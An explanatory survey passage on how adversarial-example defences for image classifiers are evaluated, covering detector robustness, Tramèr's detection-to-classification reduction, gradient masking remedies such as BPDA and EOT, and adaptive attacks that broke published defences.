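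With a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. The paper's abstract reports 0% accuracy and 0% detection, which is true only in that setting. With a budget of 0.01, success at the same false positive rate ranged from 37.4% to 100%. Even at a false positive rate of 50%, which is far too high for most services, the attack succeeded on most images with the 0.031 budget.

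The selective attack sometimes did better than the orthogonal one. Against Dense Layer Analysis at the smaller budget, it succeeded more than twice as often, so a tester should run both and count the better result for each image.

The table also does not show how much the new methods improve on a well-tuned joint loss, because Bryniarski and colleagues did not report results for one. The original figures came from the detectors' designers, who may have used weak attacks or tuned them badly. The steganalysis result is also limited because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel features.

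### Training the detector on these attacks

Defenders can respond by training the detector on images designed to evade it. *GAT* (Yin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 proposal to do this and uses adversarially trained detectors itself. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated Yin and colleagues' defence and twelve others. They observe that if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial examples, the trained model will not withstand a stronger attack.

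In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors on orthogonal attacks. They left the classifier unchanged and paired it with a second network that labels images as ordinary or adversarial. They tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes of ImageNet, with an L∞ perturbation limit of 16/255.

Before this training, the detectors recognised ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but orthogonal attacks succeeded on average 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the other two datasets, at a false positive rate of 5%. After training, the orthogonal attack succeeded no more than 5% of the time on any combination of design and dataset, and on most combinations it never succeeded.

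These results are weak evidence of robustness, because Lapid and colleagues tested the trained detectors only with PGD, the selective attack and the closely related orthogonal attack, which was used in training. They also found that detection generally improved as the perturbation budget grew. But a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack cannot become less successful. The orthogonal attack succeeded up to 17% of the time at some budgets, so the lower rates at 16/255 partly reflect a failure to find adversarial examples that exist.

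Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps at a far higher value than before training. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the gradients had become less useful to the attacker. An attack that needs no gradients, or one that starts from images found by attacking another detector, would help distinguish these explanations.

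Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report much more modest results in *Learning to Verify*. Their system keeps the original classifier and adds a verifier that starts as a copy of it. The verifier learns to correctly label images that fool the classifier and were also designed to mislead the verifier. Once trained, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's label.

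The verifier was trained against adaptive attacks. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of about 5%, it missed between 51% and 57% of the images that fooled the classifier. Four detectors without such training missed 97% to 100% under attacks aimed at their own scores. The training accounted for most of the difference. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, removing it raised the share of missed images from 53.8% to 99.8%. The activation patterns that give the method its name slightly worsened detection, though they improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

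The verifier also failed against a different kind of perturbation, limited to an L2 distance of 3.0. About 95% of successful attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. Image size may explain much of this gap. An L2 distance of 3.0, spread evenly, changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 14 levels on the 0–255 scale, but each value in a 96-by-96-pixel STL-10 image by fewer than 5.

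Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three L∞ attacks, which gave almost identical results. All three directly targeted the verifier, and one started from AutoAttack images. They tested more broadly than Lapid and colleagues, but the attacks are similar enough that these results don't show that an attack with a different loss would also fail. In *GraphRectify (2026)*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a detector only on attacks against the classifier and used detector-aware attacks in the final test, so the detector wasn't tested on the attack used in training.

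### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, given unlimited computing time at inference. Researchers have often assumed that detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly.

In this proof, "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that rejects everything.

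The new classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on x. If it accepts x̂, the label must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image, x′, but by the triangle inequality:

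d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector must therefore label x′ correctly too. For example, if ε is 8 levels and a pixel value is 120, an attacker limited to 4 levels can raise it to 124. A search within 4 levels of 124 covers 120 to 128, all within 8 levels of the original. This holds for every image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

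The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. If this detector accepts a wrongly labelled image up to ε from x, the midpoint between them must also have that wrong label. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so this contradicts the classifier's robustness at x. However, the detector may reject many unaltered images, because it accepts an image only if every point within ε/2 of it gets the same label.

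The search makes the constructed classifier impractical. If each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. Gradient methods can search for an accepted image faster, but with neural networks they aren't guaranteed to find one, even when x itself would be accepted.

### Using the proof as a plausibility check

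The proof is useful even though nobody could run the classifier, because the construction needs no training data beyond what the detector's designers used. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, for example, but does much worse on new ones. He therefore argues that a detector's claimed performance at ε should be as surprising as the same performance from a classifier at ε/2. He concedes that nobody knows whether extra computation at inference could make a classifier much more robust.

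To apply the check, a reader first needs a lower bound on the accuracy that the detector's designers claim for the whole system:

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

The reader then compares this bound with the best robust accuracy of any classifier at half the distance. The bound may be too low, because one image can count towards several of these errors. The comparison requires a false positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so an AUROC alone is not enough.

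Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector that missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4.0, at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The classifier's error rate on unattacked images was 5%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56%. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could usually replace it with a real image of another digit.

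Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, some on more than one dataset. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier with higher robust accuracy than the best available at the time. The table shows the case above and five others.

| Detector | Dataset | ε | Claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram et al. | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
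| Miller et al. | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Yin et al. | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (L2) | at least 90% | 66% |
| Yu et al. | ImageNet | 26/255 (L∞) | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth et al. | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha et al. | ImageNet | 2/255 (L∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

Most of the 12 claims exceeded the best classifier by a wide margin, though Yu and colleagues' claim exceeded it by only two percentage points. Many designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treated those results as claims about the worst case, which is harsh on any designer who claimed only to catch known attacks.

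The same calculation casts doubt on one of the two recent attempts at adversarially trained detectors, but not the other. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Lapid and colleagues' ResNet-34 detector had a reported miss rate of about zero, a false positive rate of 5% and a classifier error rate of 7%. This implies a classifier with at least 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255, which is an easier test. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's CIFAR-10 results of about 30% at 8/255 imply only 30% at 4/255, which is plausible. Classifiers have improved since 2022, so anyone checking a new claim should use a current leaderboard figure.

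Detectors with formal guarantees match the theory closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the certified classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the certified detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures are 33% and 32%. These results suggest that adding a reject option roughly doubles the distance a defence can withstand, at least with current methods.

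### What the check cannot show

A claim that looks implausible under this check needs much stronger testing than usual. It may still be true, since the designers may have made a breakthrough without noticing. Passing the check doesn't prove a claim, as Roth and colleagues' detector passed even though Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it in 2020.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch is the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This measure violates the inequality, so the check does not apply to patch detectors.

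The check also does not apply to detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, because their decisions depend on more than the image. Robustness in Tramèr's sense means that no evading image exists within ε. A detector that falls well short of this may still stop an attacker who has only a few queries and no access to its gradients.

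## How a weak attack makes a defence look robust

An implausibly high robustness figure usually means that the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. This can happen because the defence spoils the gradients that the attack follows, or because the tester ran the attack badly.

### A stand-in for the worst case

Uesato and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a model with parameters θ as its average worst-case loss:

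L(θ) = average over (x, y) of max ℓ(x′, y), over all x′ within ε of x

In place of that maximum, a tester measures the loss at the one image that some attack, f, returns:

L̂(θ, f) = average over (x, y) of ℓ(f(x), y)

L̂ is an estimate of L that can never exceed it. An ordinary test loss can be too high or too low by chance, and testing on more images reduces that error, but it does not close the gap between L̂ and L, because that gap comes from the attack.

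A designer who tries several ideas and keeps whichever scores best against f may therefore lower L̂ without lowering L. One trivial way to do this, which Uesato and colleagues mention, is to replace the classifier's probabilities with 1 for the top label and 0 for the rest. This changes no predictions, so every adversarial example remains. But a slight change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) never leaves its starting point. They suggest asking of any test whether it would have found adversarial examples if the model had them.

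They then retested five defences with attacks chosen to meet that criterion. The "earlier" figures come from their own reproductions under shared conditions, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

| Defence | Dataset, L∞ budget | Earlier attack | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | One step, computed on the undefended model | 75% | SPSA | under 10% |
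| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | Computed on 21 fixed resizing patterns | 36% | Gradients averaged over the randomness | under 1% |
| Guided denoiser (HGD) | ImageNet, 2/255 | Computed on the undefended model | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | Computed on the undefended model | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

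SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) needs no gradient from the model. At each step, the attacker picks a random direction v, which raises or lowers each pixel value by the same small amount, and measures the loss on both sides of the current image x. Suppose the loss is the true label's lead over the next label, which the attacker wants to reduce. If the lead is 1.98 at x + 0.01v and 2.02 at x − 0.01v, its slope along v is −0.04 / 0.02 = −2, so moving along v reduces the lead. One random direction gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, so the attacker averages the estimates from many directions.

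Adversarial training was the only one of the five that held up. SPSA did slightly worse against it than PGD did, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but it suggests that PGD's gradients pointed in useful directions.

PixelDefend's accuracy fell for more than one reason. The earlier attack took a single step and did not account for the defence, so even a defence with good gradients might have looked strong against it. SPSA takes a lot of computation to run on PixelDefend, and a longer search might have found more adversarial examples.

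### Three ways to lose the gradient

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training even if nobody intends it to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind | Cause | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | An operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or a numerical fault | The gradient is zero, missing or wrong | A differentiable stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
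| Stochastic | Random choices inside the defence | Two gradients computed at the same image disagree | Averaging over the randomness (EOT) |
| Vanishing or exploding | A long chain of computations before the classifier | The gradient is close to zero or enormous | A change of variables, or BPDA |

A defence can shatter gradients by rounding every pixel value, for example to the nearest multiple of 32, before classification. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But 114 becomes 128, so an attacker who can move a pixel from 100 by up to 16 levels can still change what the classifier receives.

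Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this. The tester runs the image through the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth one when computing the gradient. If the defence is a preprocessing step g that changes the image only slightly, the simplest replacement is to act as if g did nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the tester computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 96, and uses it to move the original value, 100. If the gradient stays positive, seven steps of 2 levels take the original value to 114, and the rounded value jumps to 128. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that the real defence must stay on the forward pass. Using the replacement on both passes made the attack far weaker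 against one defence and useless against PixelDefend.

Some operations change the image too much for this shortcut. Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, in which the kth of l digits is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The replacement in this case is:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66, it has a slope of 1 at the first six digits and 0 at the rest. (In the paper, Athalye and colleagues state that rounding this expression down gives back the encoding, but that would turn every digit into 0. Rounding up is correct.)

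Thermometer encoding was also fitted to a weak attack. Its designers built their own attack for the encoded inputs, trained the network on it and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. BPDA lowered that to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. The original results already suggested that the designers' white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, further than that attack did.

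Stochastic gradients need a different remedy. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value helps the attacker under 60% of a defence's random choices and hurts equally under the other 40%. A gradient from one random draw points the wrong way 40% of the time. If the attacker averages 25 draws, the result points the right way about 85% of the time. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

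∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Here t is the random transformation, and the attacker draws fresh samples of it at every step.

Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, and averaging the gradient over only ten random draws at each step was enough to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

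The random resizing and padding defence scales an image to between 299 and 330 pixels a side and places it at random in a frame of 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 patterns. Its designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these patterns and left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They had considered averaging over many more patterns but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a random sample of the patterns, and it lowered accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten.

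Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the image in a long loop. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of it is left. If each pass multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The attacker can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop does not change. To do this, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and then varies z instead of the pixels. The attacker can then ignore the loop, because f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)).

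Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that its generator network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search for the closest digit would have left unchanged. The real search is imperfect and altered them. BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images against the real defence, which kept 55% accuracy because of this flaw in its search.

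### Nine defences from one conference

These examples come from a review by Athalye and colleagues of defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The review covered the nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

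| Defence | Dataset | Kind of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
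| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The thermometer encoding figure is for the encoding alone, without adversarial training. Several of the input transformations are both random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. The strongest of them had kept more than 60% accuracy in its designers' tests.

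The detector fits the list less well. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, and it failed against high-confidence adversarial examples computed without taking it into account.

PixelDefend gives the most convincing evidence, because two teams reached nearly the same result with different attacks. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy under attack with an ordinary classifier at a perturbation budget of 0.031. BPDA lowered this to 9%, and SPSA, which uses no gradients, lowered it to about 10%.

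A defence could survive the review and still be weak. The claims for cascade adversarial training held up because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 70% at the same budget.

### Multiplying the logits by 100

A model can also mask its gradients just by having large logits. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the true label a logit of 2 and the other label a logit of 1. Multiplying every logit by 100 increases the margin from 1 to 100 but doesn't change which logit is larger. Every prediction stays the same, so the model has the same adversarial examples.

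If p is the true label's probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p − 1 with respect to the true label's logit and 1 − p with respect to the other logit. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, stores about seven significant digits, so once the margin passes about 17, p rounds to exactly 1 and both gradients become zero. The table shows the gradients with respect to the multiplied logits.

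| Factor | Other label's probability | Cross-entropy gradient, true label | Cross-entropy gradient, other label | Gradient of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −1 and 1 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −1 and 1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ or 0 | −1 and 1 |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 | −1 and 1 |

At a factor of 100, the result depends on how the computer handles very small numbers. Single precision stores numbers with full accuracy only down to about 10⁻³⁸. Some systems replace anything smaller with zero, which makes the whole gradient exactly zero. Others keep smaller numbers, with fewer digits, down to about 10⁻⁴⁵. On these systems, the gradient is only about 27 times the smallest number they can store, so multiplying it by a few small weights on the way back through the network may reduce it to zero. Above a margin of about 104, the gradient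 is zero on both kinds of system.

The attacker can avoid all this by maximising the other label's logit minus the true label's. The gradient of that loss with respect to the two logits is 1 and −1 whatever the factor, and PGD uses only the signs of the input gradient, so it takes the same steps as on the original model. Switching to a gradient-free method such as SPSA would not help an attacker who kept cross-entropy, because the computed loss is exactly 0 at the image and all around it, so SPSA would also estimate a slope of zero. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA on a difference of logits.

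In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same fault in undefended classifiers. They trained six models to tell marked from unmarked bubbles on scanned ballots. For one marked bubble, a ResNet-20 gave logits 97.8 apart (49.2 and −48.6), and the computed gradient was zero.

The attacks used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, a ResNet-20 trained on both clear and ambiguous marks kept 64.7% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 0% under an attack on the logit difference. With cross-entropy, the model even looked safer at this budget than at 4/255, where its accuracy was only 16.8%.

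A zero gradient does not prove that adversarial examples are nearby, though. A second ResNet-20, trained without ambiguous marks, also had zero gradients, and the cross-entropy attack left its accuracy at 100% at every budget. Attacking the logit difference instead lowered accuracy only to 99.5% at 16/255, and to 0% only when the attacker could change pixels without limit. The broken cross-entropy attack had therefore given nearly the right accuracy at small budgets, but only by luck.

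A tester can also repair cross-entropy itself. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that divides all logits by the current margin, treated as a constant, before computing cross-entropy. In the example above, this turns a margin of 100 back into 1 and the gradient back into 0.27. Unlike a loss based on the difference between two logits, it also keeps information about all the labels. Yu, Xu and colleagues derive a better scaling factor than 1 and report that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting attack is stronger than attacks using earlier losses.

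### When the gradients are fine

The guided denoiser (HGD) in the first table is an ordinary differentiable network placed in front of a classifier, and it did not mask its gradients. Its designers described their test as white-box, but they computed the attack on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting images through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues ran standard PGD on the two networks together, accuracy fell from 75% to 0%. Researchers still use HGD as a defended victim in transfer tests.

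An attack can also stop too early. If it may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, ten steps of half a level can change a value by at most 5, so the attack never reaches most of the images it is allowed to try. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed before it stopped improving. They also reject claims of robustness that depend on limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps. A defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is slower to attack but no more robust.

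An attack that searches from a single starting point can get stuck. If an attack on a given image succeeds from 30% of random starts, at least one of five independent starts will succeed 83% of the time. How much extra starts help depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks on their adversarially trained networks reached similar losses from different starts, so extra starts would add little there. By contrast, Uesato and colleagues cite networks trained on single-step attacks, which mask their gradients unless the attack starts from a random point instead of the original image.

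The attack may also optimise the wrong objective. PixelDefend also proposed a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns a low likelihood. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. Uesato and colleagues added the image's likelihood to the attack's loss, and the detector caught none of the resulting examples. The generative model assigned these examples higher likelihoods than it assigned the original photographs.

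Testing with targeted attacks can also make a defence look more robust than it is. Forcing one chosen label is harder than causing any error, so a defence that resists targeted attacks may still misclassify most images under an untargeted one. Athalye and colleagues therefore consider robustness to untargeted attacks a stronger claim for a defence than robustness to targeted ones, and a successful targeted attack a stronger result than a successful untargeted one.

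It helps to identify a test's fault before trying to fix it. More steps will not help an attack whose gradient is exactly zero, and BPDA will not help one that leaves the defence out. A test can also have several faults at once, as did the test of stochastic activation pruning, which used one step and one random draw.

### Masking since 2025

Gradient masking still appears in new work, mostly in defences that process the image before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests whether compressing an image with a neural network and reconstructing it removes adversarial perturbations. One such network, Hyperprior, seemed robust at first, but not after the attack was changed.

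| Attack on Hyperprior | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 78.8% |
| Black-box PGD | 48.8% |
| BPDA, treating the compression as if it did nothing | 10.9% |
| BPDA, with another network in place of the compression | 1.0% |

A tester who had stopped at white-box PGD would have reported nearly 79% accuracy under attack. The black-box attack did better with less information, which was a sign that the white-box attack was weak. The choice of replacement in BPDA also mattered, since the simplest version still left about a tenth of the images correctly classified.

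Other compression networks in the same tests, designed for more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under these attacks. Against one of them, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, which suggests that gradient masking does not explain its robustness. But at a budget of 16/255, BPDA sometimes beat it, so some masking may appear at larger budgets.

The simplest form of BPDA computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares simple filters and JPEG compression with purification by diffusion models. Filters and compression change an ordinary image very little, so this approximation gives a good gradient. It works much less well for diffusion models, which change even unattacked images considerably. Surviving the simplest BPDA is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion-based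 defence is robust.

The alternative is to compute the true gradient through every purification step, which normally takes more memory as the number of steps grows. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) proposes a method that avoids this growth, and combines it with EOT because purification is also random.

Even with full gradients, the result depends on how the tester handles the randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-tests of diffusion purification. One used full gradients and EOT and found a robust accuracy of 46.8%, while the other controlled the randomness and found 16.8%. A real attacker knows how the defence draws its random numbers but usually not which ones it will draw. Controlling the randomness removes that uncertainty and makes the attack easier, so the lower figure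 does not show that the first attack was weak.

Some recent claims still need this kind of testing. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies an image's internal features instead of its pixels. It reports 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 71.7% for the best earlier method. The test used AutoAttack, which the paper calls an adaptive attack, although it was not designed for this defence. Anyone repeating the test should first confirm that gradients pass through the purification steps, and then try an attack written for CLIPure.

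## Designing an attack for a particular defence

An adaptive attack, meaning one written for a particular defence, is not necessarily strong. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and defeated them all, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. By then, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But defence designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

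Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all thirteen defences had originally been tested against adaptive attacks, but in their own case studies they found no such test for four of them.

### From the source code to a working attack

The tester starts by reading the paper and the code to find reasons the defence might still be vulnerable. The code matters more because it defines what the defence does. One of the thirteen papers contains much theory about a new training loss, but the finished classifier simply picks the closest of ten fixed target vectors, one for each class.

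Reading the code can also reveal mistakes. Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which proposes a detector, left the sign operation out of its code for projected gradient descent (PGD). Without the sign, the attack barely changes images that the classifier is confident about, because their cross-entropy gradients are tiny. The faulty attack succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with more than 32% for an attack using a loss with steadier gradients. The detector used the same faulty code to estimate how far an image was from the nearest adversarial example, so the mistake probably weakened the defence too.

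The next step is to find the component that the claim of robustness depends on. One defence, a generative classifier, computes four scores for each class and adds them up. Its designers attacked the sum and could not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, even with perturbations of up to 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scores and found that only one differed much between classes. They attacked that score alone and lowered accuracy to below 5% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

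The tester then states what an input must do to defeat the defence. If the defence includes a detector, the input must get a wrong label and also have normal values for every statistic the detector computes. A feature adversary is one general way to do both. The tester picks an ordinary image of another class and alters the input until the network's internal values match those of that image. Anything the defence computes from those values is then almost the same for the two images. This attack defeated the generative classifier and its detector on every CIFAR-10 image.

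The attacker's loss should be simple and consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tested its detector with an attack whose loss added four terms together, two of which had no usable gradient. The detector rejects an image if noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if the image is too far from a decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead made one adversarial example with high confidence, which resists noise but lies too far from the boundary, and then searched the line between it and the original image for a point that passes both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial images.

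An attack with a suitable loss can still fail if its search isn't thorough. Another defence trains several networks to disagree with each other. Its designers tested it with three nearly identical attacks of ten steps each and reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack succeeded on the remaining images. It starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

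If the attack fails, the tester works out why and changes the loss or the search method. This is easier with a simple attack, so Tramèr and colleagues added complexity only after a simpler version had failed. EMPIR, for example, is a defence in which three networks vote on the label, and they attacked it using the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was not consistent, because an attacker needs only two of the three votes and may waste effort on the third. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, whereas EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at a budget three times as large.

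### Three of the thirteen defences

The table gives results for eight of the thirteen defences on CIFAR-10. The budget is 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others. Figures are accuracy under attack, except for The Odds Are Odd, where they are the share of attacks detected.

| Defence | How it works | Original test | Re-test | What the original test missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
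| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest activations in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | The output jumps, so gradients mislead |
| The Odds Are Odd | Detects unusual reactions to noise | 71.4% | 0% | Adversarial examples can have ordinary confidence |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Picks the closest target vector | 24% | under 0.5% | The attack should target those vectors directly |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% | Unneeded operations spoiled the gradient |
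| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to disagree | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped too early |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with random images | 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 35% | 15% | The attack did not average over the dropped pixels |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class | 30% | 11% | The attack could pursue the wrong detector |

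A defence idea can still have value when its measured accuracy falls. ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack even without the preprocessing, which is unusual for a network trained without adversarial examples. Mixup inference, by contrast, added almost nothing, since the network it protects keeps 42.5% accuracy on its own.

The Odds Are Odd shows how a precise statement of the goal leads to an attack. The detector adds noise η to an image and checks how much this reduces the predicted label's lead over each other label. For predicted label y and another label i, the score is:

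S = (z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ) − average of (z(x + η)ᵧ − z(x + η)ᵢ)

Here z stands for the logits, the lead is the predicted class's logit minus another class's, and the score is the amount by which noise reduces that lead. Suppose that noise reduces the lead on an ordinary image from 10 to 9, which gives a score of 1. An attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example stops just across the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise returns that image to its true label and changes the lead to −6, so the score is 6.1. PGD instead keeps raising the confidence in the wrong label after crossing the boundary. If its image has a lead of 40 that falls to 25 with noise, the score is 15. The detector catches both attacks because their scores are well above the ordinary image's.

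The detector's designers had averaged PGD's gradients over the noise (EOT), but the classifier's confidence on the resulting images was still abnormally high. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example must have both ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. They chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and those of the adversarial image x′, ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖². The detector caught 17% of these adversarial images, and none when they averaged the new loss over the noise.

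Tramèr and colleagues initially found asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence from Yin and colleagues, convincing. In this defence, a classifier picks a label, and a detector trained for that label then accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. The detector with the highest score may not be the one for the label the classifier picked, so the loss can rise without bringing the attack closer to success. For example, if the classifier labels a cat "dog" while the "ship" detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the "ship" score and the "dog" detector still rejects the image.

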